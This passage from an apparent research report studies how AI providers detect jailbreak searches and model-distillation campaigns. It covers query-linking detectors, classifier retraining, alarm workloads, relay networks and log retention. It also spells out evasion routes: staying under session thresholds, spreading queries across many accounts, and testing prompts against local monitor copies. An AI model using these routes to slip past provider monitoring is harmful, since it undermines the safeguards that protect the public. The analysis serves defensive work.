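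Checking each account separately avoids this dilution. A search of 660,000 queries from one account would fill 440 windows entirely with the attacker's queries. Choosing the reference is difficult, however. In the tests, the innocent windows came from the same collection as the reference, so the detector compared film reviews with other film reviews. A provider could compare an account's queries with that account's past queries, but a new account has none. If it instead compared a new law firm's queries with the provider's average traffic, it would find a large difference even if the firm was innocent.

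The reference also has to be free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues made attack queries 1% of the reference, the detection rate for windows with a 5% share of attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference, the detector flagged 62.7% of windows without attack queries and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% share, because the latter matched the reference. A copying campaign that ran unnoticed for months could contaminate a reference this way. An 11-hour search probably could not, provided the reference came from older traffic.

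Liu and colleagues ran one test with an adaptive attacker, who chose queries that looked more like innocent ones. The detection rate fell from 84% to 70% at a 5% share but stayed at 100% at shares of 10% or more. The accuracy of the attacker's copied model also fell, from 76% to 67%. The test used only one collection of film reviews, and Liu and colleagues expect that stronger adaptive attackers could match normal traffic more closely.

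### Linking similar queries within a session

That detector does not test whether one query leads to another, although this is what distinguishes a search from other bulk traffic. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, looked for such connections. Their system, AdvGuard, protects system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company places before its users' text. Attackers often extract these instructions by rewording a request many times, and some use programs that learn from each answer, so their traffic fairly closely resembles an extended search.

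AdvGuard handles each query in up to four steps:

1. A classifier reads the query alone and blocks it if it is clearly an attempt to extract the instructions.
2. If the query passes, AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query in the session. It links the two if their similarity is above a threshold, which it sets using 10,000 innocent queries. Linked queries form a group.
3. AdvGuard adds up the similarities along each group's links. A statistical test picks out a group whose total is far above the others'.
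4. A small neural network examines how the links in that group are arranged and how strong they are. If the group looks like an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Suppose each link has a similarity of 0.8. Two innocent questions that happen to be alike would form a group with a total of 0.8. Thirty rewordings of one request would have 29 links and a total of 23.2.

The fourth step is needed because legitimate work, such as repeatedly editing an essay, can also produce a large total. The arrangement of the links between queries may help distinguish such work from an attack. If each query is a variation of the one before, the group forms a chain, and if all are variations of one original, it forms a star. An extended search should look more like a chain or a branching tree, and best-of-N sampling more like a star. Nayan and colleagues point out that neither shape indicates malice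 by itself.

One test of AdvGuard mixed four published attacks into five public collections of innocent queries, with one attack query for every nine innocent ones. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the innocent ones. A separate test used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, to compare AdvGuard with and without its later steps.

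| Steps in use | Attack queries caught | Innocent queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 69% | 18.3% |
| Classifier, links and statistical test | 100% | 6.7% |
| All four steps | 100% | 3.2% |

This is good evidence that linking queries reveals something a classifier misses, at least for attempts to extract hidden instructions. Most of the gain came from the links themselves, and examining how they were arranged then halved the false positives.

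Nayan and colleagues also placed AdvGuard between two automated attack programs and four small open models. The programs recovered the exact instructions in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. They responded to AdvGuard's refusals as they would to any other answer, but nobody had redesigned them to avoid forming a group.

An attacker who changes sessions often enough could avoid forming a group of queries large enough for AdvGuard to judge. AdvGuard requires at least 30 queries because it performed poorly on smaller groups. In one test, it caught 98% of attack queries with a minimum of 30 but only 45% with a minimum of five. It also looks at one session at a time, and the study excludes attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading queries out would make an attack less efficient. That may be true of an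 attack that depends on a continuing conversation, but UK AISI's search could have continued from a new account. At 29 queries each, its 660,000 queries would fit into about 23,000 sessions. That number would be a serious obstacle if each session required a new account, but not if the attacker could just open a new chat.

Of these experiments, AdvGuard's jailbreak test comes closest to detecting a search for a jailbreak. Nayan and colleagues used 1,050 queries from the collection published with PAIR, one of the automated searches from 2023. AdvGuard caught 93.65% of them and wrongly flagged 10.11% of innocent queries. LLM Guard, a free tool that judges each query alone, also caught 93.65% and wrongly flagged 12.70% of innocent queries.

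The identical detection rates suggest that AdvGuard's own classifier made most of the detections and that linking queries added little. PAIR's searches are so short that many would end before a group reached 30 queries. Another tool flagged 99% of innocent queries and caught only 11% of the jailbreaks, which looks more like a mistake in the set-up than a real result. The test is weak evidence of how AdvGuard would perform against a search of several hundred thousand queries, which would give it far more to link.

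### Within one conversation and across several

In some jailbreaks, the attacker asks for slightly more with each message. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security company Zscaler that evaluates the conversation as a whole. An encoder summarises each message separately. A second small model then compares the summaries in order and can also use particular words from any message.

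Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. Some conversations came from public collections and others were synthetic, including innocent ones written to resemble attacks. The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the innocent conversations. When they replaced the second model with a plain average of the summaries, the detection rate fell to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%. The relationship between messages therefore carries information that individual messages lack.

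One kind of attack in the training data resembles a short search by hand. After a refusal, the user keeps rewording the request until the model complies. The detector keeps only the last 24 messages, but it could still recognise this pattern in a single conversation of ordinary length. A search program can instead start a new conversation for every attempt, which would leave the detector only one message to judge each time. Hu and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

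Attackers can also divide a harmful task into questions that look innocent and ask them in separate conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides a way to test defences against this. Its attacker has two models, a weak one that refuses nothing and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The attacker tries to get as much help as possible without triggering a refusal or an alarm, and the defender sees only the attacker's stream of queries.

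The benchmark generates questions that the weak model finds difficult and the strong model consistently refuses, so the attacker needs the strong model and has a reason to hide. Dividing up these questions helped the attacker more than earlier methods did, and detectors that judged each prompt alone had trouble detecting this. The benchmark also introduces stateful defences, but the only claim made for them in its list of contributions is that they "show promise", which is much more cautious than the detection rates of 90% and above in the other studies.

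A task divided into separate queries needs different monitoring from an extended search. The queries may have little in common, so a detector that links similar queries could miss them, and few of them would trigger a safeguard classifier. The provider has to work out what the answers would achieve together. For an extended search, the provider can use software to count repeated queries and classifier flags, which is much easier.

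### Learning from new jailbreaks

A provider can also use past traffic to improve the classifier that judges each new query. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent queries dated from February to December 2023. The innocent queries came from WildChat, and most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users shared and voted on them.

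Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of data, with labels that people had checked. Each week, the classifier labelled the new queries, and they retrained it on all the data so far. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the retrained classifier missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for one that they never retrained. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1%, it missed 0.3%, compared with 4.2%. Retraining on correct labels worked no better than retraining on the classifier's own.

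Retraining the classifier on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues built the 3,000 website examples by combining only 76 different texts with thousands of harmful requests, so much of the test involved recognising a text that the classifier had seen before. Retraining also depended on having enough checked labels at the start. When the first set covered one week instead of a month, the retrained classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

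Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to avoid it. An extended search breaks this assumption. A classifier that learns from its own labels would label the successful query harmless, and retraining might then make it more likely to miss similar jailbreaks.

A second proposed method, active monitoring, looks for new jailbreaks by examining what a query makes a model do. It starts with exchanges whose answers a filter has flagged as harmful. A language model separates the possible jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then combines the possible jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, and tries the combinations on a small model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the text as a universal jailbreak.

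Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It did much better than the retrained classifier on jailbreaks from two automated search methods that were not in the training data.

| Source of the jailbreaks | Caught by retrained classifier | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

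These percentages count only jailbreaks that produced harmful answers. The jailbreaks were the end results of automated searches, and a classifier that caught 99.8% of familiar jailbreaks missed most of these. If a provider overlooked a search, active monitoring could help it find the resulting jailbreak once the attacker started using it. Monitoring would still miss a jailbreak that hid the harmful answer from the filter in the first step, or one that worked on the provider's model but not on the small one.

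An attacker who has a copy of the detector can run the search without using the provider's API. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who tested their prompts on a monitor running on their own computers, where the provider would have no record of the search. With each monitor's false-positive rate set at 1%, these attackers got at least 79% of harmful answers past every existing monitor in the study. Aremu and colleagues more than halved the attackers' success with a monitor that depends on a secret key. A copy made without the key doesn't reliably predict what the real monitor will catch.

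Providers therefore have a reason besides commercial secrecy to keep their classifiers private. UK AISI's team had to send its queries through the commercial APIs, so the companies had a chance to notice them.

### How many alarms people would have to review

Suppose a provider uses Liu and colleagues' detector to check a million accounts a day, with one window of 1,500 queries from each. Ten of the accounts are running a search, and the detector catches all ten. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, it also flags about 3,000 innocent accounts. If each alarm takes a reviewer 15 minutes, the day's alarms take about 750 hours, a full day's work for 94 people.

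The 0.3% is uncertain because it corresponds to only about six false alarms in 2,100 innocent windows, and many of those windows probably shared queries. Another run in the same study, also with a clean reference, gave 1.1%. At that rate, the provider would have 11,000 alarms a day and need about 340 reviewers.

The provider could wait for two alarms in a row before involving a person. If false alarms were independent, only nine innocent accounts in a million would trigger both. In practice, a customer whose work is unusual on Monday will probably look unusual on Tuesday, so the number would be much higher. But the same customers would trigger the alarms each time, so the provider could review each one once and record the result, and the workload would fall after the first few weeks.

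The other false-positive rates can be scaled up in the same way, though each applies to a different unit.

| Detector | Unit | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues, retrained classifier | Query | 99.7% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, attacker's queries only | Window of 1,500 queries | 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Piet and colleagues, active monitoring | Query | 95.9% | 1% | 10,000 |
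| Hu and colleagues | Conversation | 92.1% | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| Nayan and colleagues, hidden instructions | Query | 91–100% | up to 3.4% | up to 34,000 |
| Nayan and colleagues, jailbreaks | Query | 93.65% | 10.11% | 101,100 |

The false-positive rates in the table can't be compared directly, because the retrained classifier judges single queries and Liu and colleagues' detector judges windows of queries. At 600,000 queries a minute, the classifier would raise 864,000 false alarms a day, even though its rate is the lowest in the table. The same traffic would fill 576,000 windows, and Liu and colleagues' detector would raise about 1,700 false alarms. People can't review 864,000 alarms a day, so the provider has to let software act on single-query alarms or combine them by account, as in sequential testing.

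Review also takes time. If the 94 reviewers spread the 3,000 alarms over a working day, some accounts would wait nearly eight hours, by which time an 11-hour search would be mostly finished. The provider could review the newest accounts first. Slowing flagged accounts while they wait would also slow 3,000 innocent customers.

### Test traffic and real customers

All of these rates come from collections of text that researchers assembled, not from a provider's live traffic. Piet and colleagues say that testing on real user traffic would be the most accurate method, but that privacy restrictions rule it out. Four of the studies took some or all of their innocent conversations from WildChat, which contains questions that real people typed into a public chatbot. A company that sends thousands of requests an hour through an API behaves quite differently, and the tests included few or no examples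 of such traffic.

None of the studies reports a test on prompt-tuning software, coding agents or authorised safety evaluations, the legitimate uses most likely to cause false alarms. AdvGuard would probably link the near-identical prompts from any of these into a large group. Its false-positive rate varied even between collections of ordinary conversations. In one test with a mixture of attacks, it wrongly flagged 0.10% of innocent queries from one public collection and 3.40% of those from WildChat. A provider whose customers differ from both collections could see a rate outside this range.

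Attacks were also much more common in the tests than they are likely to be in practice. They made up 10% of the queries in AdvGuard's main tests, about 17% of Piet and colleagues' data and 42% of Hu and colleagues' conversations. This makes an alarm look more reliable than it would be in real traffic. In Hu and colleagues' test, 95.9% of the flagged conversations were jailbreaks. If only one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, about 3% of the conversations flagged by the same detector would be jailbreaks.

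These tests include few attackers who know the detector, and even fewer API customers. Among the detectors that compare several queries, only Liu and colleagues' was tested against an attacker who had changed the queries to avoid it, and that attacker was copying a model. The results for the others are better read as what a provider could expect against an attacker who didn't know the provider was watching for patterns.

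Providers have their own unpublished detectors and could run a much better test than outsiders can. OpenAI and Anthropic both reproduced UK AISI's search, so each can generate a complete log of one. They could mix that log into a day of real traffic, on one account or split across a thousand, and count how many queries pass before a detector raises an alarm and how many innocent customers it flags. They could then repeat the test with attackers who know how the detector works, to measure how much its performance depends on secrecy.

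## Covert high-volume use that providers have caught

Providers found distillation campaigns among real customers, which the experiments on language-model traffic did not include. Like an attacker running an extended search, someone copying a model through distillation has to send a great many queries without losing access. The campaigns are therefore the best public record of how long hidden high-volume use can last and what reveals it.

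### Many accounts with few queries each

The first detailed disclosure of 2026 came in February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers with large pools of accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with those of unrelated customers.

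On average, each of the 24,000 accounts sent just under 700 queries. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows seven times that many per minute, and a programmer with a coding agent could easily send 700 in a few days. A volume limit low enough to catch these accounts would also catch a large share of honest customers.

The average varied by campaign. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 queries each. Accounts in the other two campaigns averaged fewer than 600.

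In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns by at least seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's news summary of the findings, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table compares how thinly the campaigns spread their queries.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
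|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Just under 700 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, one operation | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

The Moonshot operation in the last row would be the hardest to find by volume. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Many of the queries were therefore real questions from people, and an account that sends six of them a day looks like an ordinary user's.

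Even the largest campaign was small compared with a big provider's total traffic. Alibaba's busiest day would amount to about five minutes of traffic on OpenAI's API, at the 600,000 queries a minute assumed earlier.

Anthropic itself concluded which companies were involved. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's later claims, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The number of accounts and what they sent matter more for detection than who ran them.

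### What gave the campaigns away

Anthropic's example of a distiller's prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write the same thing, but the prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. Anthropic also looks for highly repetitive structure and for content that would be especially useful for training a model.

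DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested that a program was dividing one workload among them. Anthropic compared network addresses and request metadata as well. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in DeepSeek's case it led to particular researchers. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

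Some of these clues seem to result from carelessness, and a more disciplined operator might not leave them. Anthropic also lists most of them as grounds for attributing the campaigns to particular companies, so it may have first noticed the campaigns in some other way.

A provider that judges each exchange alone could miss other high-volume misuse besides distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a studio whose dating apps used Claude to play invented people. The studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, more than three times as many as in UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. The deception lay in telling users that the people were real, so it wasn't visible in any single exchange.

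The US government published its own list of warning signs in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The authors are the country's signals-intelligence agency, its cybersecurity agency and its federal police. They advise AI companies to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and to monitor the following in particular:

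- the ratio of an account's usage to its subscription
- new accounts that immediately use as much as they can
- traffic at the scale of a large enterprise

The first sign makes sense because, according to the agencies, distillers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A flat-rate subscription that runs day and night would stand out from one used by a single person. But all three signs depend on accounts being used heavily, and Moonshot's accounts with six queries a day would probably have shown none of them.

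The agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see, because distillers spread their work to avoid detection at any single point. When one route is blocked, the distillers' software automatically switches to another. Khilar's slowdown test checks for this behaviour, though honest teams with backup accounts can also trigger it.

Finally, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is less useful. They say that distillers already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. A provider could adapt the idea to an extended search by blocking some harmless queries from a suspected account. A program whose only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each query would then get some false feedback. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse service and might never find out why.

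### How long they lasted

The agencies say the distillation began by late 2024, almost two years before their advisory. Providers noticed it before the advisory. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning.

The advisory's dates are also approximate. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

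Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it could follow the process through to the launch of MiniMax's model. The campaign therefore seems to have continued for some time after Anthropic noticed it, either because Anthropic chose to watch or because new accounts replaced those it closed.

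Public accusations did not end the campaigns either. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack", but the total Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba includes activity from July. Anthropic had named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, but both were sending far more queries by the summer. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July, compared with 150,000 in the whole February disclosure, and more than 23 million to Moonshot from May to July.

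Anthropic reports that in May 2026 it banned all accounts associated with a platform that supplied Claude to scientists in countries where the company offers no service. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind the accounts. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, while the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

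A stolen account may last longer than a fraudulent one, because it comes with a real customer's history. In another case from the same period, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic doesn't say how many queries they sent. At 50 queries a minute, an attacker could send 1.5 million in three weeks, more than twice as many as UK AISI used in its search against Anthropic.

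These durations are hard to compare because they start and end at different events. For an extended search, the most useful measurement would be the number of queries sent before the first alarm. Anthropic's February disclosure does not give that number for any of the three campaigns it describes.

### Relays and their scale

The distillers used relays, which are services that pool many accounts and issue their own keys to customers, so the provider sees the relay and not the person using it. Relay software can bill each customer separately and record their prompts, so the relay's operator may know exactly who sent a query.

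Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* reports that Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 of these relays over eight days, and that the count later rose to more than 80,000. They were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. A provider that blocked the largest host's addresses would therefore miss nearly nine relays in ten.

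All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays used one of two freely available programs. This could mean that nearly all operators use these programs, or that the researchers' method works best on relays that run them. The count may therefore leave out operators who wrote their own software, and these operators are likely to be more sophisticated.

The researchers also measured the traffic of some relays. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent about 14 terabytes to a cluster of 304 relays and received more than 7 terabytes back. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes.

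The traffic to Anthropic could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not see the prompts or answers, so they could not confirm whether any of it was distillation. The ratio of 58 bytes sent for each one received is also ambiguous. Distillation might be expected to return more data, because a distiller wants long answers. A coding agent that resends a large project with every request, or a customer who sends many images, would also produce a lopsided ratio.

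An outside observer who saw only the volume of such traffic, and not the text that the provider has, would have no reason to single out an extended search. At about four bytes a token, the 660 million tokens assumed earlier for UK AISI's search come to 2.6 gigabytes, or 3% of what those seventeen relays uploaded in eight days.

An account can reveal little about the people behind it. In one case that Anthropic investigated, someone had opened a relay's account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. Within days, the account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies, intermediary computers that hide a user's address, which were shared with an account farm it had already banned. Evidence from that earlier ban exposed the relay's account.

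### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99% since the September report.

The figure refers mainly to reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Distillers value reasoning more than answers because it shows another model how to solve a problem. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. A distiller who only wanted the final answers might lose much less.

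The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a new three-part defence. Anthropic restricts how reasoning can move between accounts. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract it. The company responds to repeated attempts with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

The first two measures also make a campaign easier to notice. Each query yields less reasoning, so a distiller would have to send 10 to 100 times as many to get the same amount. For Alibaba at its peak, that would mean 30 million to 300 million queries a day, or 3% to 35% of all queries at the traffic assumed earlier for OpenAI's API. Even a crude alarm on total volume might catch the upper end of that range.

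Anthropic says that its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests and is "roughly as robust" as the classifiers that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. That comparison is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will hold, since UK AISI's search beat an earlier version of the biological classifiers. A classifier that can be beaten can still be useful against a distiller, though. An attacker looking for a universal jailbreak needs only one success, but a distiller needs millions of successful extractions, so a defence that stops 99% of them is still largely effective.

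The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some of these bans came less than two hours after a campaign began. That is a best case, not an average, but the earlier campaigns ran for weeks or months.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude generated no answer, to make repeated attempts more expensive. This would add little to the cost of an extended search if blocked queries cost the same as in UK AISI's test. If the classifier blocked one query in three, the charge for 220,000 blocked queries would be about $110. Distillers would pay more because they send longer requests in far greater numbers.

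These measures also affect honest customers, who might have to pay for requests that the classifier blocked by mistake. Several developers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions on conversations and reasoning. Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That loss is real but not enormous, given that OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025.

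Anthropic measured all of these results itself, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. It can only count what it recognises as distillation. If some distillers changed their methods and escaped detection, what they collected would go uncounted, and the reported fall would be larger than the real one. The figures describe attacks Anthropic has already faced, and Clubic adds that the company doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

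OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which an automated attacker tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

This is a large improvement, but the test measured only whether extraction worked, not whether OpenAI would have noticed it. At 0.2%, an attacker would still succeed about once in 500 attempts, so OpenAI has reason to investigate coordinated activity in addition to using these safeguards, as it says it does.

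### From distillation to a jailbreak search

Most distillation campaigns are far larger than any published search for a jailbreak. Alibaba's campaign, at 151 million exchanges, was about 230 times the size of UK AISI's 660,000-query search against Anthropic. But providers have also caught campaigns smaller than that search, at least when the campaigns left other clues. DeepSeek's campaign in the February disclosure had 150,000 exchanges, and Lawfare mentions a 100,000-query attack that Google found on its Gemini model.

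A search should be easier to find than distillation because it triggers flags. A distiller's questions about coding or data analysis might not have triggered any until providers built classifiers for distillation.

A relay would spread a search's flags across many accounts without hiding them. Suppose an attacker sent 660,000 queries through a relay with 20,000 accounts, or 33 each, and the classifier flagged one query in ten. About 97% of the accounts would have at least one flag, compared with 1.6% of honest accounts that sent 33 queries, at the refusal rate from Anthropic's trial on real traffic. If the provider could link even some of the relay's accounts through their logins or payments, the share of flagged accounts would set that group apart from almost any other.

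However, relays weaken bans as a deterrent. Under the earlier assumptions, a search would use up 22,000 accounts if the provider banned each one at its tenth flag, and the network that Anthropic described in February had nearly that many. The relay's operator opens the accounts, so the attacker spends money instead of time. An operator who lost thousands of accounts to one customer's search might well refuse to serve that customer again, but would first have to work out which customer was responsible.

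An attacker running a search may not leave some of the clues that exposed distillers. The Chinese companies had to disguise where they were, which left traces in network addresses and account registrations. An attacker in a country that the provider serves can open an account with a real name and payment card. If one such account were enough for the whole search, the provider would have no other accounts to link to it and would have to rely on flags raised on that account and the pattern of its queries.

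The timing of a ban also matters more for a search than for distillation. A distiller who loses access halfway through a campaign keeps half the data. An attacker running a search gets nearly all the benefit at the end, so a ban prevents a finished jailbreak only if it comes before the search succeeds. Even then, the attacker could resume the search on another account.

Anthropic's fastest bans for distillation would be quick enough to interrupt a search as large as UK AISI's. At 1,000 queries a minute, an attacker could send 120,000 queries in two hours, less than a fifth of the number in that search. If the provider banned every new account within two hours, it would interrupt the search five times before it finished. Anthropic has not reported such ban times for accounts that were searching for a jailbreak, and it may look harder for distillers because they are building competing products.

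### The campaigns nobody caught

The public record contains only campaigns that a provider detected, so no one can calculate a detection rate from it. If Anthropic found ten campaigns in a year, the published cases would look the same whether it had missed one or ninety.

Providers also don't publish every case they catch. Anthropic says that it chose the cases in its September report because they were the most notable and novel, and that they are not typical. A small search that the company noticed and stopped on the first day might never appear in a report. A search by someone who succeeded, used the jailbreak a few times and left would not appear either.

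The clues in the record have the same bias. If a provider finds campaigns by looking for shared payment methods, the campaigns it finds will tend to have them. This gives other providers a reason to look for shared payment methods too, but it doesn't show how common they are among all campaigns. Likewise, the rise from 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure to 151 million for Alibaba alone could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

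A provider could estimate what it misses by comparing its own findings with someone else's. Team Cymru has given the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. If a provider traced 10,000 of those relays to accounts on its service and had already banned the accounts behind 6,000, this would suggest that it catches about 60% of relays of the kind Team Cymru can see. The rate for all relays would probably be lower, because an operator careful enough to hide from Team Cymru is more likely to have hidden from the provider too.

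Outside researchers have no comparable list of jailbreak searches. They can find relay servers by scanning the internet, but a search run from an ordinary account leaves its main trace in the provider's own logs.

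## What providers record, verify and share

A provider can find a search in its logs only if they still contain the text, or at least the flags, when somebody looks. An 11-hour search would fit within any of the retention periods below. Even a five-week search, by an attacker who matched honest customers' flag rate, would leave most of its queries in a 30-day log. Whether a provider keeps any text therefore matters more than how long it keeps it, and depends on the model, the customer's contract and the company selling access.

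### How long the text lasts

OpenAI can keep API text beyond its usual 30 days if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs the text to prevent harm. Google keeps prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days. For most Google models, Google Cloud instead logs prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and stores them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

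Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that Anthropic deletes API text within 30 days unless an exception applies. If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

A provider that promises to delete text within 30 days may delete it sooner. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversations by default, except with its most capable models. For a model outside that exception, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's published terms therefore don't establish that the company could review the previous day's unflagged queries.

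The exception is for what Anthropic calls Covered Models, which in November 2026 were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for these on every platform that sells them.

| Service | Ordinary exchanges | Flagged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API, most models | No more than 30 days | Up to 2 years |
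| Anthropic API, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log | Prompts only, up to 90 days |

The last of these policies would leave out the query that finally worked, because the classifier didn't flag it. Google could then have trouble finding and blocking the jailbreak.

### What zero data retention leaves

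OpenAI doesn't say what happens to the classifier's results under zero data retention, though it presumably keeps a count. Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged text for up to two years, even under a zero data retention agreement. If a search triggered 66,000 flags, Anthropic might therefore have the text of 66,000 exchanges to read, while OpenAI might have only the count of flags.

Some features have to store text regardless of the customer's contract. Anthropic keeps bulk jobs for 29 days, and OpenAI excludes them from zero retention, so an attacker who used bulk processing would leave text on the provider's systems.

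Both companies grant opt-outs from retention customer by customer, so an anonymous attacker can't just choose to opt out. The opt-out matters more when the attacker uses a key stolen from an approved company, or is one of that company's employees or users.

Both companies changed these arrangements in 2026. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, leaves the text in storage that the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges there. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text.

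OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model. Under one variant, it keeps the text encrypted and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, for investigating severe risks, its staff may read what the classifiers flag. In both cases OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to an honest business but would also warn an attacker to stop.

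Anthropic's counterpart is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in autumn 2026. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but badly if the attackers are the people who receive the flags. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which presumably makes that rare.

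Neither company explains whether its software can compare text held by different customers. If each customer's text stays in separate storage under separate keys, a search spread across several customers would be hard to piece together from the text alone. The provider might still notice similar alerts from several customers at once.

### Looking for patterns without reading the text

Anthropic introduced an earlier tool, Clio, in 2024. Clio uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts a description of each group instead of the transcripts. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups with few users, which could also hide a search run from one account. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* help index still lists an article on how Clio analyses usage patterns.

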